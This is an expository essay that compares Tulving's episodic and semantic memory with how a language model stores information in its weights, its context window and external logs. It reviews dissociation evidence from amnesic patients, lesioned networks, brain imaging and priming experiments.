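# Tulving's episodic and semantic memory as a model for what an AI system knows and what it has recorded

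## Two kinds of memory and the places an AI system keeps information

In 1972, the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which is memory for particular events, from semantic memory, which is general knowledge that a person holds without reference to when or where they learned it. In an example from the reference publisher Salem Press, remembering that you ate cereal this morning is episodic, and knowing that cereal is a common breakfast food is semantic. The distinction became one of the standard divisions in the study of human memory.

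People who build and audit AI systems have since borrowed Tulving's distinction. In their version, the two-store picture, a language model's trained weights are its semantic memory, and the text of the current conversation and the stored logs of past ones are its episodic memory. The picture has practical appeal because investigators can use it to decide where to look. They can test the model to find out what a system knows and search the logs to find out what it has recorded. This approach is reliable only to the extent that the two places match the two kinds of memory.

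### Tulving's distinction and how it changed

In March 1971 Tulving helped to run a conference in Pittsburgh on organisation in memory. Several speakers discussed how people understand language and used a new term, "semantic memory", from an unpublished dissertation by Ross Quillian. Tulving recalled in 1987 that this did not sound like the memory psychologists had studied since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work of 1885, mostly by giving people lists to learn and testing them afterwards. He then wrote a chapter about the difference. He took the word "episodic" from a small book by S. Munsat, who had written of "nonepisodic" memory. He admitted that the distinction was not original, since philosophers and students of memory disorders had already made similar ones.

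*An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, a 2020 review by Renoult and Rugg, quotes the definitions from that chapter. Episodic memory "receives and stores information about temporally dated episodes or events", and about how those events relate in time and space. Semantic memory is the memory a person needs to use language. It holds words and their meanings, concepts, and rules for working with them. One of Tulving's examples of an episodic memory was meeting, on a summer holiday, a retired sea captain who knew more jokes than anyone else he had met. Knowing what a sea captain is, by contrast, requires semantic memory.

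Tulving also wrote that only episodic memory refers back to the rememberer's own life. Semantic memory holds no record of how its contents were acquired, so an experimenter cannot tell from someone's knowledge of canaries when or how they learned it. Semantic memory supports inference and generalisation, and he thought it less prone to forgetting. He also noted that remembering is itself an event and can create a new episodic memory.

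In 1972, Tulving used the distinction between episodic and semantic memory as a way of sorting information. He wrote of "stores" and "systems" but called the distinction a "pre-theoretical position", and most psychologists readily accepted it on those terms. In *Elements of Episodic Memory* (1983), he made the much stronger claim that the two are functionally separate systems, each able to operate without the other and governed at least partly by different principles. This started a long argument. In *Origin of Autonoesis in Episodic Memory*, Tulving recalled that his Yale colleague Bob Crowder firmly opposed dividing long-term memory at all, and he conceded that the evidence in 1983 was not much better than in 1972. Stronger evidence came later, some of it from K.C., a man who lost all memory for personal events after a brain injury but kept most of his earlier general knowledge.

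According to *Episodic Memory* (Tulving, 2002), Tulving also admitted in his 1983 book that he had been wrong to treat word-list experiments as studies of episodic memory. Episodic memory concerns what happened, where and when, but the experimenters had almost always asked only about the "what". They had also assumed that a person who correctly picks out a word from the list consciously remembers seeing it there. Later research showed that a person can give the same correct answer while recollecting the moment, while knowing only that the word was on the list, or without any awareness of having seen it before.

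Awareness gradually became central to Tulving's definition. By 2002 he held that the essence of episodic memory was the combination of a self, a subjective sense of time, and autonoetic awareness, his term for the awareness of reliving one's own past. The change matters for borderline cases. Tulving still counted knowing that Lavoisier died on the guillotine in Paris during the French Revolution as semantic memory, even though the event has a date and a place. Remembering one's own first visit to the Louvre is episodic.

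"Episodic memory" has at least two meanings, and anyone who applies the term to a machine has to pick one. An engineer can check whether a database meets the 1972 definition, but it is far from clear how anyone would check it against the 2002 definition.

Tulving kept two points through his revisions that are easy to overlook when another field borrows his terms. The first is that the two systems overlap and interact. In 1972 he called them "partially overlapping", and in 1983 he wrote that they interact "virtually all the time". The second is that his account of retrieval deliberately draws on both. A cue meets a stored trace of the event, semantic memory supplies part of the cue's meaning, and the result combines the two.

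Tulving also held that few if any laboratory or clinical tasks involve a single system. For example, a person asked whether a word was on a list may remember it or may guess from general knowledge. When critics asked how to tell which system a given memory belonged to, he replied that such questions "are uninteresting and lead nowhere". His reply is awkward for the two-store picture, which assigns each memory to one system or the other.

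### How a language model keeps information

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

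The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the standard procedure. The training program takes a huge collection of text and, at each position, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next. The size of the error is the loss. For a single token it is

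loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For a whole text it is the average over all the tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69. If it gave it one chance in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6, and if it was certain and right, the loss is zero. A low loss therefore means that the text was unsurprising to the model. After each batch of text the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and then moves on to the next batch.

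Each text slightly adjusts the same weights as all the other texts, and no document is filed separately under a heading. Lin describes the result as a lossy compression of the training data. Researchers have to measure how much of any single document survives. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples or on human ratings of its answers, which changes the same weights that carry its knowledge.

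Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, even if a user tells a chatbot their birthday a hundred times. The input does change. The context window is the text available to the model while it produces its next word: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any added documents. While processing this text, the model computes intermediate values for each token and keeps them for later predictions. Several works name the memory carried by these temporary values, including *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026), which distinguishes this "activation memory" from the "parametric memory" in the weights.

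The context window does not carry over from one conversation to the next. *CALMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for chatbots, points out that even a window of two million tokens contains nothing from yesterday's session. Details can also be lost within a session, because many products replace the older turns with a summary when a conversation outgrows the window.

Information that has to outlast the conversation without entering the weights goes into ordinary computer storage. This may include interaction logs, which are records of past conversations or actions, as well as user profiles, document collections and databases. The model cannot access any of these directly. In retrieval, a program searches the storage for passages relevant to the current question and copies them into the context window, where the model processes them like any other text. A log entry affects the model's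 answers only if a program retrieves it or a developer uses it as training data.

### The two-store picture and its rivals

In *Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model*, Li and Li (2024) conjecture a "duality" between Tulving's theory and language models. They find it straightforward to match semantic memory to the knowledge in a model's weights. They match episodic memory to the input context because the context preserves order in time. Tulving's later work held that episodic memory lets people re-experience past moments, which Li and Li interpret, for language processing, as "time-series" information. Text in the context window arrives as a sequence, and the model receives the position of each token. They argue that weights cannot hold such a series, because a date fine-tuned into a model is just a number there and not a recollection of the past.

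Receiving tokens in order is different from re-experiencing a moment. Token positions show that one word came before another, but not that the conversation took place on a Tuesday. A recipe pasted into the context window also arrives in order, even though it is general knowledge. Li and Li label the context window episodic because of how it works, regardless of what text it contains.

Lin gives the same window a different label, "bounded working memory", meaning a limited workspace for the task in hand. *Position*, by Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), helps clarify the difference between the two labels by breaking human episodic memory down into five properties. It lasts, its owner can reason about it explicitly, it forms after a single exposure, it concerns one specific instance, and it ties that instance to its circumstances. On their account, human working memory can have all of these except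 the first. When they score AI methods in the same way, the context window matches working memory, lacking only long-term storage. Efficient fine-tuning gives lasting memories that a model can reason about, but it lacks the other three properties. Ordinary retrieval from a document store is long-term and explicit, but doubtful on single exposures and specific instances. It does poorly on circumstances because developers tend to store chunks of text with little information about where they came from. That weakness reflects common practice more than any limit of storage, and a log with a date and a speaker attached to every line would do better.

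Another approach is to classify AI memory by place and by kind separately, rather than assume that each place holds one kind. *Human-inspired Perspectives* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this and finds examples of every combination. The fact that Australia lies in the Southern Hemisphere is general knowledge whether a model learned it from its training text or a program fetched it from a knowledge base. The paper recommends keeping obscure or fast-changing facts in outside stores, such as a film database that someone updates with new releases. It finds only a few examples of episodic memory in a model's weights, since developers train models to recognise cats but seldom to recall one cat at a certain place and time. One example is a system for answering questions about long first-person videos, which its developers trained on questions and answers with timestamps.

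This survey appeared in the same year as Li and Li's paper, so the two-store picture had a competitor from early on. Some engineers have since put both kinds of memory outside the model's weights. In *CALMem*, the "episodic" part searches the conversation history and the "semantic" part searches structured facts that the AI agent has written down.

Other recent authors use Tulving's terms without most of his theory. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, use "episodic" and "semantic" only as design vocabulary. They use "episodic" as a reminder to store an event with its time, participants and source, and they warn that the system retrieves "engineered records, not human recollections". Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, deny that language models have lived episodic memory, meaning memory of personally experienced events with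 their sensory, spatial and emotional surroundings. When researchers edit a model's "memory", they change a factual association, a temporary state, a behavioural tendency or a stored record.

The denial weakens the two-store picture less than it seems to, because Salehjahromi and colleagues have something close to Tulving's later concept in mind. A defender of the picture can return to the 1972 concept, drop the talk of re-experiencing, and make only a checkable claim about contents: contexts and logs hold dated events, while weights hold general knowledge.

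### Four tests for a store

Tulving's descriptions of 1972 and 1983 suggest four questions to ask of any store, whatever its makers call it:

1. Does it hold particular events?
2. Does it keep the time and source of what it holds?
3. Can a single exposure write to it?
4. Can someone remove an item from it without harming general knowledge?

For an AI system, the events that correspond to personal experiences are individual encounters, such as one conversation, one action or one training document. A model that gives the right year for the French Revolution has shown that it knows a historical fact, but not that it holds any information about the particular page on which the date appeared.

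The test of time and source comes from Tulving's remark that semantic memory contains no record of how its content was acquired. Writers often say that episodic memory depends on context, but Renoult and Rugg point out that "context" can mean either the circumstances of learning or the cues present at retrieval. By 1983 Tulving thought that general knowledge might depend on retrieval cues just as much as memory for events does. Only the circumstances of learning distinguish episodic from semantic memory, so a model does not pass this test just because its answers change with the wording of a question.

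An event happens once, so a memory of it has to form from a single exposure. A store that can't record something after one exposure therefore shows evidence of not being episodic. Recording it is weaker evidence that the store is episodic, because people can learn facts as well as events from one exposure. Tulving held this view by 1983, and Renoult and Rugg cite later experiments in which people learned new concepts from a single trial.

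The removal test is based on the claim that each system can work without the other. It is stricter than Tulving's claim because it applies to single items, while he was talking about whole systems. Language models have difficulty meeting this standard. According to Salehjahromi and colleagues, nobody has yet shown, with high precision, the deletion of one association from a model that leaves related knowledge unchanged. Han and colleagues rate outside stores as the best kind of memory for deleting items and tracing where they came from, and memory inside the model as the worst. But an entry in a film database can also be deleted cleanly, even though it is general knowledge, so easy removal may depend more on the storage medium than on the kind of memory in it.

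How long a record lasts separates a context window from a log, or working memory from long-term memory, but not events from facts, so it is not among the four.

The four tests do not measure the awareness of reliving an event. They cover what a store contains and what people can do with it, and Tulving insisted that behaviour and conscious experience are not necessarily correlated. A log that records the date and user name of every conversation could pass all four tests, but hardly anyone would suppose that it relives those conversations. The log would be episodic by Tulving's 1972 definition but not by any later one.

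## When a dissociation shows two memory systems

Most of the evidence that episodic and semantic memory are separate systems comes from people with brain damage who lost one of them and kept much of the other. Psychologists call this a dissociation, meaning that an injury or a change in an experiment affects performance on one task but not another. Engineers use the same reasoning when they switch off part of an AI system to see which abilities suffer, so it matters how much a dissociation can prove.

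### From test scores to systems

Suppose a psychologist gives people one test on events they took part in and another on general facts. The invented scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| | Events | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Uninjured people | 95 | 95 |
| Patient A | 20 | 90 |
| Patient B | 85 | 30 |
| Patient C | 80 | 60 |
| Patient D | 30 | 45 |

Patient A shows a single dissociation. The injury may have destroyed a system for remembering events, or the event questions may just be harder. If both tests use one memory system and the event questions depend on it more heavily, moderate damage will greatly lower the event score and barely change the other. The uninjured people's equal scores don't rule this out, since both tests may be easy for someone with an intact memory.

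Patient B lost the facts but kept the events, so difficulty is a poor explanation. If the event questions were simply harder, an injury that wiped out the facts should have wiped out the events too. Together, patients A and B form a double dissociation.

A single memory system could produce the scores of patients C and D, even though they look like a double dissociation. C does better on events than on facts, and D does better on facts than on events, but C scores higher than D on both tests. This could happen if the factual score drops quickly with mild damage and then levels off, while the event score holds up at first and then collapses. The two curves would cross, so whether a patient did better on facts or events would depend only on the amount of damage. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this a resource artefact.

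Patients A and B avoid this problem. If having more of the shared resource never lowers either score, A's lower event score means that A has less of the resource left than B. But then A's factual score could not be higher than B's, and it is 90 to B's 30. Comparing patients on the same test therefore gives much stronger evidence than comparing one patient's better and worse subjects.

That argument fails if having more of the resource can lower a score. For example, a readiness to answer from general knowledge might help people with factual questions but mislead them about events, so a change in that single process would raise one score and lower the other. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can mimic double dissociations as well as single ones, and they proposed a stricter test called reversed association.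 If one process drives both scores, and each score responds to it in a consistent direction, then the two scores must either always move together or always move in opposite directions. A reversed association is a set of results in which the scores move together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. In the table, the event score rises from A to B while the factual score falls, but both scores rise from B to the uninjured people, so no single process of that kind fits all three rows.

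Even a reversed association shows only that more than one thing varies. To conclude that those things are episodic and semantic systems, a researcher has to assume that each test depends mainly on the memory it is named after, which Tulving doubted. The researcher also has to assume that the patients' brains were organised alike before their injuries and did not reorganise much afterwards, and that no other design would produce the same pattern of results when damaged. Bullinaria cites a 1988 list by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice of other designs that can produce dissociations when damaged, including overlapping processing regions.

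### The patients

In 1958 the neurologist Nielsen reported that patients could lose their memory for personal experiences or their memory for acquired facts, and that "Either may be lost without the other." According to Tulving, almost no one noticed the report. Researchers were focused on H.M., a patient who had trouble with both kinds of memory after surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes.

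K.C. was 30 when a motorcycle accident damaged many regions of his brain, including the medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus. His intelligence, language and short-term memory remained normal, and he could still play chess and the organ. He knew the make and colour of a car he had once owned. He knew that his parents had a summer cottage and that he had spent a lot of time there, and he knew where it was and how long the drive took in weekend traffic. But he could not remember a single occasion at the cottage, or any other event in his life from before the last minute or two. He also could not say what he was going to do later that day.

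The contrast is very sharp for K.C.'s memories from before the accident. One objection is that people use their general knowledge often and seldom go back over most events, so the knowledge may have survived because of rehearsal. Tulving answered that K.C. could explain the difference between stalactites and stalagmites, which he had probably not rehearsed much, but could not recall leaving his home along with tens of thousands of other people after a train carrying deadly chemicals derailed nearby. Tulving still granted that the rehearsal explanation was logically possible.

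The contrast is less sharp for anything after the accident, because K.C. had difficulty both learning new facts and remembering new events. Tulving and his colleagues therefore taught him under controlled conditions. In one experiment he studied 64 three-word sentences, such as "student withdrew innuendo", over many widely spaced trials. In another he studied 96 joke definitions, such as "performs a daily massage" for a toothbrush. He slowly learned a substantial part of both sets and retained it normally for weeks and months, but he never recalled having visited the laboratory. He saw each item for only seconds at a time, while each visit lasted hours, so rehearsal does not easily explain why he remembered the items but not the visits.

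The cases of developmental amnesia are clearer evidence than K.C.'s in some ways. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998), in *Episodic and Declarative Memory*, discuss three young people whom Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues had described the year before. All three had had damage to both hippocampi since very early in life, and scans showed no damage to the surrounding cortex. They had great difficulty remembering daily events and met the accepted clinical criteria for amnesia. Yet they had learned to speak, read and write, and made near-normal progress through school. Unlike K.C., they had acquired nearly all of their knowledge after the injury. Repetition is still a possible confound, though, because children meet the facts taught in school many times but experience each day's events only once.

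K.C. and these three all resemble Patient A. The proposed Patient B is a person with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease that begins in the anterior (front) part of the temporal lobe. Tibon, Greve and colleagues (2026), in *Neural activations and representations during episodic versus semantic memory retrieval*, describe it as a loss of knowledge across all the senses, with memory for events relatively spared until later. Early Alzheimer's disease typically shows the opposite pattern.

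The contrast between Alzheimer's disease and semantic dementia is the least clear-cut of the cases. Both diseases spread, so the contrast holds only for a time, and the tests have often been badly matched. Tibon and colleagues cite a study of Alzheimer's patients that measured episodic memory with story recall, face recognition and a complex drawing, but semantic memory by having people name pictures, sort them and list members of a category. Those tests differ in much more than the kind of memory involved. *Memory Traces* (Chauvet, 2024) quotes earlier researchers who acknowledged reports that people with semantic dementia remember recent daily events well, but who found the experimental evidence on their new learning sparse and inconsistent.

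Semantic dementia also poses a problem for Tulving's own theory. In the model that Tulving and Markowitsch defend, information reaches episodic memory only through semantic memory, but once stored, it can be retrieved from either system independently. A patient could therefore lose either kind of memory formed before an injury and keep the other. Under this model, someone may learn new facts without remembering events, but nobody with badly impaired semantic learning should form normal memories of events. If people with semantic dementia did form such memories, they would complete the double dissociation but also count against the theory. A defender could answer that these patients keep enough general knowledge to register what happens to them, and the evidence Chauvet quotes is too limited to settle the matter.

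### Tulving's critics

Douglas Hintzman objected in 1984 that dissociations mean little if no theory predicted them. Tulving agreed that the early evidence was "scanty at best". The 1998 model is a better answer because some findings would contradict it. Tulving and Markowitsch said they would give up its anatomical part if researchers found patients with damage limited to the hippocampus who had normal episodic memory but could not learn new facts. A close correlation across people between memory for recent events and learning of new facts would count against the wider theory. Neither finding had been reported when they wrote.

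Henry Roediger and his colleagues disliked what they called the "metaphysics of identifying hidden systems". In a 1987 paper with Teresa Blaxton, Roediger worried that psychologists would keep adding kinds of memory, as an earlier generation had kept adding instincts. Tulving replied that his critics were treating systems as a rival to explanations in terms of mental processes, when he had always meant the two to complement each other. His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much evidence a new system needs. Neal Cohen, who did believe in multiple systems, remarked that one could just as easily divide memory into memory for things with sharp boundaries and memory for things with fuzzy ones. By 2002 Tulving could point out that episodic memory had become a permanent part of the field and memory for fuzzy things had not, but this is better evidence of what psychologists accept than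 of how the brain is organized.

Larry Squire's objection, the most specific, is that a single declarative memory system handles both facts and events, and that more damage to it produces worse memory for both. Squire and Stuart Zola suggested that the young people Vargha-Khadem studied had kept a little episodic memory, enough to learn facts slowly. Tulving replied by citing K.C., who learned his sentences and definitions with no sign of episodic memory. Squire could still say that K.C. had some too faint to detect, but this would be very hard to disprove, which is a weakness in Squire's proposal.

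### Damage to a single network

Tulving wrote in 2002 that it was difficult to imagine an injury removing all of someone's episodic memory and sparing the rest unless the two were already separable in the healthy brain. The critics Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon had compared learning about memory from brain damage to learning about a computer by hitting it with a sledgehammer. Researchers can test this method by damaging artificial neural networks, whose design they know.

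The best-known attempt concerns reading. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined a network that showed a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words without having a separate component for each. Two patients show the same dissociation. CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Each patient did better than the other on one type of word, as A and B do in the table, which is why it looked as though the brain has a separate component for each type.

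According to Bullinaria, the network, which Plaut had built with Shallice, converted a word's spelling into a pattern of meaning and the meaning into a pronunciation. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with layers of 10 units in between. "Clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units to bring a roughly correct meaning closer to the exact one. Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 40 words until it got them right, and then removed connections. Removing connections early in the path from spelling to meaning mostly harmed its performance on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mostly harmed its performance on concrete words.

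This happened because the modellers gave concrete words more features of meaning, and the clean-up units work better with more features. Abstract words had fewer and depended more on the direct path from the spelling. Every word used both sets of connections, to different degrees. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that, by the standard reasoning, the two results would still be evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

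Plaut also warned against drawing conclusions from single patients. Lesions of the same size in the same part of the network varied in their effects, and some harmed the type of word that the average lesion there spared. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* takes this further and uses a network with only one route and one mechanism. The network's apparent double dissociations were just the two tails of a bell curve. Neurologists tend to write up their most striking patients, who may also come from the tails.

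The simulation used only forty words and layers of 10 units, and networks this small can mislead. In earlier work, Bullinaria and Nick Chater found that convincing double dissociations in small networks tended to disappear as the networks grew, because a single unit in a small network can matter so much that it acts as a module by itself. In large networks that spread processing evenly across their units, they found only single dissociations. But Bullinaria does not dismiss Plaut's result as an accident of size. The two sets of connections did different jobs, and the remaining disagreement is over whether to call them modules.

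Plaut's double dissociation did reveal a division of labour inside the network, but a researcher who named the parts after the test categories would have described that division wrongly. I find this lesson about labels the most useful one here.

Requiring a reversed association would not have prevented the mistake. The network read both types of word correctly when undamaged, so its three states also meet that requirement.

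Bullinaria trained a network of 100 hidden units on regular and irregular items, presenting some 20 times as often as others. The network learned the frequent and regular items first and lost them last when it was damaged. A uniform network that had met its facts many times and each event once would therefore lose the events first, even though it had no separate episodic system. Patient A shows this pattern. K.C.'s forgotten evacuation also fits it, because the evacuation happened only once, so the controlled learning experiments are better evidence against the rehearsal explanation than the evacuation is.

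Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for uncovering the structure of the mind, but that particular cases can still be evidence for or against particular models. Even a single dissociation may be hard for some models to reproduce.

### Brain imaging of healthy people

If the two systems are separate in a healthy brain, scans might show it. Tulving relied on early studies in which remembering events activated the right frontal lobe and retrieving general knowledge seldom did. But that area was also active when people tried to recognise something and failed. Tulving took the activity to reflect a "retrieval mode", the state of searching one's past, which is different from a memory store.

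Tibon and colleagues tried to match the two tasks much more closely. They scanned 40 people and kept 36 in the analysis. During the scan, each person looked at company logos and tried to recall a brand name. In the semantic task, the right answer was the logo's real brand. In the episodic task, it was a different brand that the person had seen paired with the logo in an earlier study session. The researchers compared successful with failed recall within each task so that the general effort of looking and searching would largely cancel out.

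The researchers had predicted that the two kinds of recall would depend on different regions, but the data from established episodic and semantic networks favoured no difference by a factor of about 13. When they compared patterns of activity, which might reveal differences in what the brain represents, the factor was about 23. They also divided the active areas into 16 smaller regions and compared all 120 pairs. Only two pairs showed a convincing difference in the predicted direction. Both included a region in the right frontal lobe that earlier research links to checking retrieved information, so these differences may not reflect memory itself.

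The study is limited because its scanning method may have reduced the signal from the hippocampus and the researchers recorded people only during retrieval. They suggest that the brain might encode events and facts differently but retrieve them with the same machinery. Tulving and Markowitsch proposed nearly the opposite, with encoding linked and retrieval independent. Han and colleagues cite the study in their survey of AI memory when they say that the distinction helps separate traces of events from abstracted knowledge. The distinction may well help designers, but the study is an odd source to cite for it because the researchers looked for the distinction in the brain and mostly failed to find it.

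Other scans give mixed results. *The convergence and divergence of episodic and semantic functions* reports a clear difference in part of the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, where activity rose above its resting level during an episodic task and fell below it during a semantic one. But the study compared whole tasks, which leaves more room for differences unrelated to memory. *Varying demands for cognitive control reveals shared neural processes* tested 46 people on strong and weak memories of both kinds and found that the weak ones engaged a common area in the left frontal lobe. *The shared and unique neural correlates*, with 48 participants, favours a continuum from unique events, through repeated events and facts about oneself, to general facts.

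The two kinds of memory also mix within a single act of remembering. In *A Toaster in the Bathroom*, Zoellner, Heinen and colleagues (2025) had 60 people explore a virtual home in which some objects were in unexpected rooms. Someone trying to remember where the toaster was may rely on a memory of seeing it in the bathroom or on knowing that toasters belong in kitchens. If the toaster had been in the kitchen, a correct answer would not show which of the two the person had used.

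### A language model as an amnesic patient

A chatbot without stored logs looks rather like K.C., because it can discuss the French Revolution but has no access to yesterday's conversation. To explore the likeness, Chauvet gave a small language model, Mistral 7B, a test that Tulving and Michael Watkins had given to people in 1975. The model received 16 target words in batches of four. Each target came with a context word that either rhymed with it or had a related meaning. Chauvet then asked for each target twice, once with a new rhyme as the cue and once with a new related word.

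When the model had studied a word alongside a related one, it recalled the word from a related cue about 49% of the time, compared with 52% for people. With a rhyming cue, it recalled the word 11% of the time, compared with 45% for people. Many of the model's wrong answers were words strongly associated with the cue but never on the list. Chauvet suggests that general knowledge from training often overrode what the model had just read, and asks whether language models belong somewhere between semantic dementia and episodic amnesia.

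The gap on rhymes is a single dissociation, and task difficulty may explain it. The model could not reliably produce rhymes when Chauvet was preparing the test, so he took them from a pronouncing dictionary. A more basic problem is that the word list was in the same chat as the questions, and so in the context window. K.C. performed normally over intervals that short. His trouble began after a minute or two, and this test did not cover delays that long. A result from one small model of that period is also weak evidence about current models.

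A deployed model differs from K.C. in other ways too. He lost memories, whereas the model's weights never stored its conversations. He could learn new facts if someone repeated them often enough, but a deployed model cannot unless its developers train it further. However, if a program places yesterday's log in the context window, the model can quote the conversation exactly. When people described an event from his past in detail, K.C. said he neither remembered it nor found it familiar. He could know that he had spent time at the cottage, as someone might know it from reading an old diary, and a model with a retrieved log is closer to that reader than to a person remembering.

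Neuropsychologists have to infer the parts of a brain from what patients can and cannot do, whereas engineers already know that the weights and the log are separate files and need to find out what each contributes. If they delete the log, the system can no longer answer questions about yesterday's conversation, but its general knowledge is unaffected. If they badly damage the weights, the system loses both its facts and its ability to read the log, even though the log is intact. These two results show only a single dissociation, and to show a double one, researchers would have to remove facts from the weights while leaving the model able to read the log.

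## Jacoby and Dallas: recognising a word and perceiving it more easily

K.C. and the other patients lost one kind of memory and kept another. Psychologists have found a different split in people with healthy brains. Someone who has read a word once can often read it more easily the next time, whether or not they remember the first time. In *On the Relationship Between Autobiographical Memory and Perceptual Learning* (1981), Larry Jacoby and Mark Dallas tested undergraduates to compare this gain with ordinary recognition. Their results make it harder to work out what a person or a machine has recorded, because one event can leave more than one measurable effect.

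### The 1981 experiments

The students worked through a list of words and later took one of two tests, which Roediger (1990) describes in *Implicit Memory*. In the recognition test, they picked out the studied words from a longer list that also contained new ones. In the identification test, the same words flashed up for about 30 milliseconds each, and the students tried to read them aloud. The experimenters presented this as a reading test and did not mention memory.

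Priming in the identification test is how much more often people identify studied words than new ones. In an experiment with much the same method (Jacoby, 1983, *Perceptual Enhancement*), students identified 67% of the rare words they had just studied and 30% of rare words that were new.

Jacoby and Dallas varied how the students encountered the words. Some tasks directed attention to a word's letters, others to its sound or meaning. Some words appeared as anagrams for the students to solve. The experimenters also changed the study time, repeated some words, and had students hear some words instead of reading them. The table draws on later summaries of the results by Jacoby and by Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork, whose summary appears in *Measures of Memory* (1988).

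| Change at study | Recognition | Identification of flashed words |
|---|---|---|
| Attending to meaning instead of sound or letters | Much better | No change |
| Solving an anagram instead of reading the word | Much better | No change |
| Longer study time | Better | No change |
| A second presentation, after a gap | Better | Better |
| Same sense (sight or hearing) at study and test | Better | Better |

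Other researchers repeated the finding about meaning with different tests of priming, such as completing a word from its first three letters or naming a picture. Gail McKoon, Roger Ratcliff and their colleagues doubted that dissociations like this one were reliable, but Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork reviewed a wider set of studies and found the main dissociations fairly stable. Reading a word does not always produce priming, though. In one experiment they reviewed, people had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words, and having read some of the words in the typed instructions did not help them.

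The finding about meaning is a single dissociation, so identification might just be a less sensitive measure of the same memory. That can't explain a 1983 experiment by Jacoby, which Roediger describes. Students read a word such as "cold" on its own, read it next to its opposite, "hot", or saw "hot" and came up with "cold" themselves. They were best at recognising the words they had come up with and worst at recognising those they had read without the opposite, but this order was reversed in the identification test.

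People still did better on both tests with words read alone than with new words. Together these results form a reversed association, which was Dunn and Kirsner's test for more than one underlying process.

### Two ways to recognise a word

Jacoby and Dallas proposed that people can recognise a word on two different grounds. One is recollection, in which they remember something about the occasion when they saw the word, such as an image it brought to mind. The other is fluency, or how easily they process the word. If a word seems unusually easy to read, they may take this as a sign that they saw it recently.

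This explains most of the table. Thinking about a word's meaning or working on an anagram gives a person more to recollect later, but doesn't make the printed word easier to see. A second presentation helps with both recollection and perception. If a person sees the word at study as well as at test, it is easier to read, and recognition improves to the extent that they rely on fluency.

Fluency is fallible evidence of a past encounter because a word can be easy to read for other reasons. Huber, Clark and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of repetition priming on recognition memory*, used this to test whether fluency influences recognition. They showed people a word immediately before they had to judge it. In their model, a brief showing speeds up processing of the word and makes it more familiar, while a long one weakens the response to the word and makes it less familiar. Five experiments confirmed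 the model's main predictions. However, Wagner and Gabrieli, in *On the Relationship Between Recognition Familiarity and Perceptual Fluency*, argue that familiarity and ease of perception come from distinct processes. If so, priming in the identification test may tell us little about how people recognise words.

A past encounter can also affect judgements that have nothing to do with remembering. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork cite experiments in which people rated statements they had met before as more likely to be true. They also describe a study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia that can follow years of alcoholism. The patients first met words such as "reed" in a context that called for the less common spelling. When they later heard the words and had to write them down, they tended to choose that spelling, even more than people without amnesia did. But they were much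 worse than those people at recognising which words they had met.

### Why this is not the split between events and facts

Jacoby and Dallas compared two effects of seeing a word in the laboratory, so their experiments don't test Tulving's distinction between episodic and semantic memory. The students knew what "cold" meant before they arrived, and still knew it however they studied the word. A test of the distinction would have to compare their memory of seeing "cold" in the laboratory with their knowledge of what it means. Recognition can seem episodic and identification semantic, because recognition involves judging a past event and identification only requires reading. Tulving himself used dissociations between tests like these to support his distinction, and critics objected.

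By 1990 Tulving had put priming outside both of his categories. In *Priming and Human Memory Systems*, Tulving and Schacter (1990) called it a kind of memory that is "not procedural, semantic, or episodic" (procedural memory underlies skills). They made an exception for conceptual priming, which involves a word's meaning, because they thought it depended on semantic memory.

Priming gives a mixed result on the four tests for a store. It resembles episodic memory in that a single exposure can produce it and it depends on which particular words the person met. But reading a flashed word more easily doesn't let someone know when or where they saw it before. Similarly, a language model's unusually low loss on a text from its training data doesn't indicate when or where the model encountered it. Both effects can show that an event left a trace without showing that its time and source were recorded.

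### A record of the whole event, or a separate system

In 1969 John Morton proposed that people have a "logogen" for each word they know, an abstract detector that responds once it has enough evidence. In his theory, reading a word temporarily lowers the amount of evidence its logogen needs. Priming is therefore a brief change in general knowledge of words, with no record of any particular reading.

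Jacoby thought that priming lasted too long and depended too much on circumstances to fit this explanation. He argued that people store each encounter with a word as a whole, including how it looked and what they thought about it. A flashed word is a good cue for the visual part of that record. A recognition test provides other cues and lets people use the meaning as well. Two tests can therefore give similar or different results, depending on which parts of the record their cues retrieve.

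To support this, he looked for conditions that affect priming in the same way they were known to affect recognition. In one experiment, 36 students read 90 words aloud. For half of the students, 90% of the words in the identification test came from that list, and the experimenters told them so. For the others, 10% did, and the experimenters didn't mention the connection. The advantage of studied words over new ones was 35 percentage points in the first group and 18 in the second, even though Jacoby compared the same words in both. The groups differed in both their instructions and the mix of words, so this experiment can't separate the two influences.

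Delay also reduced priming. In a second experiment, the advantage was 37 points straight after study and 19 points a day later. In another, ten students studied a new list every day from Monday to Friday. At the end of the week they still identified 73% of the words they had read once on Monday, compared with 61% of new words.

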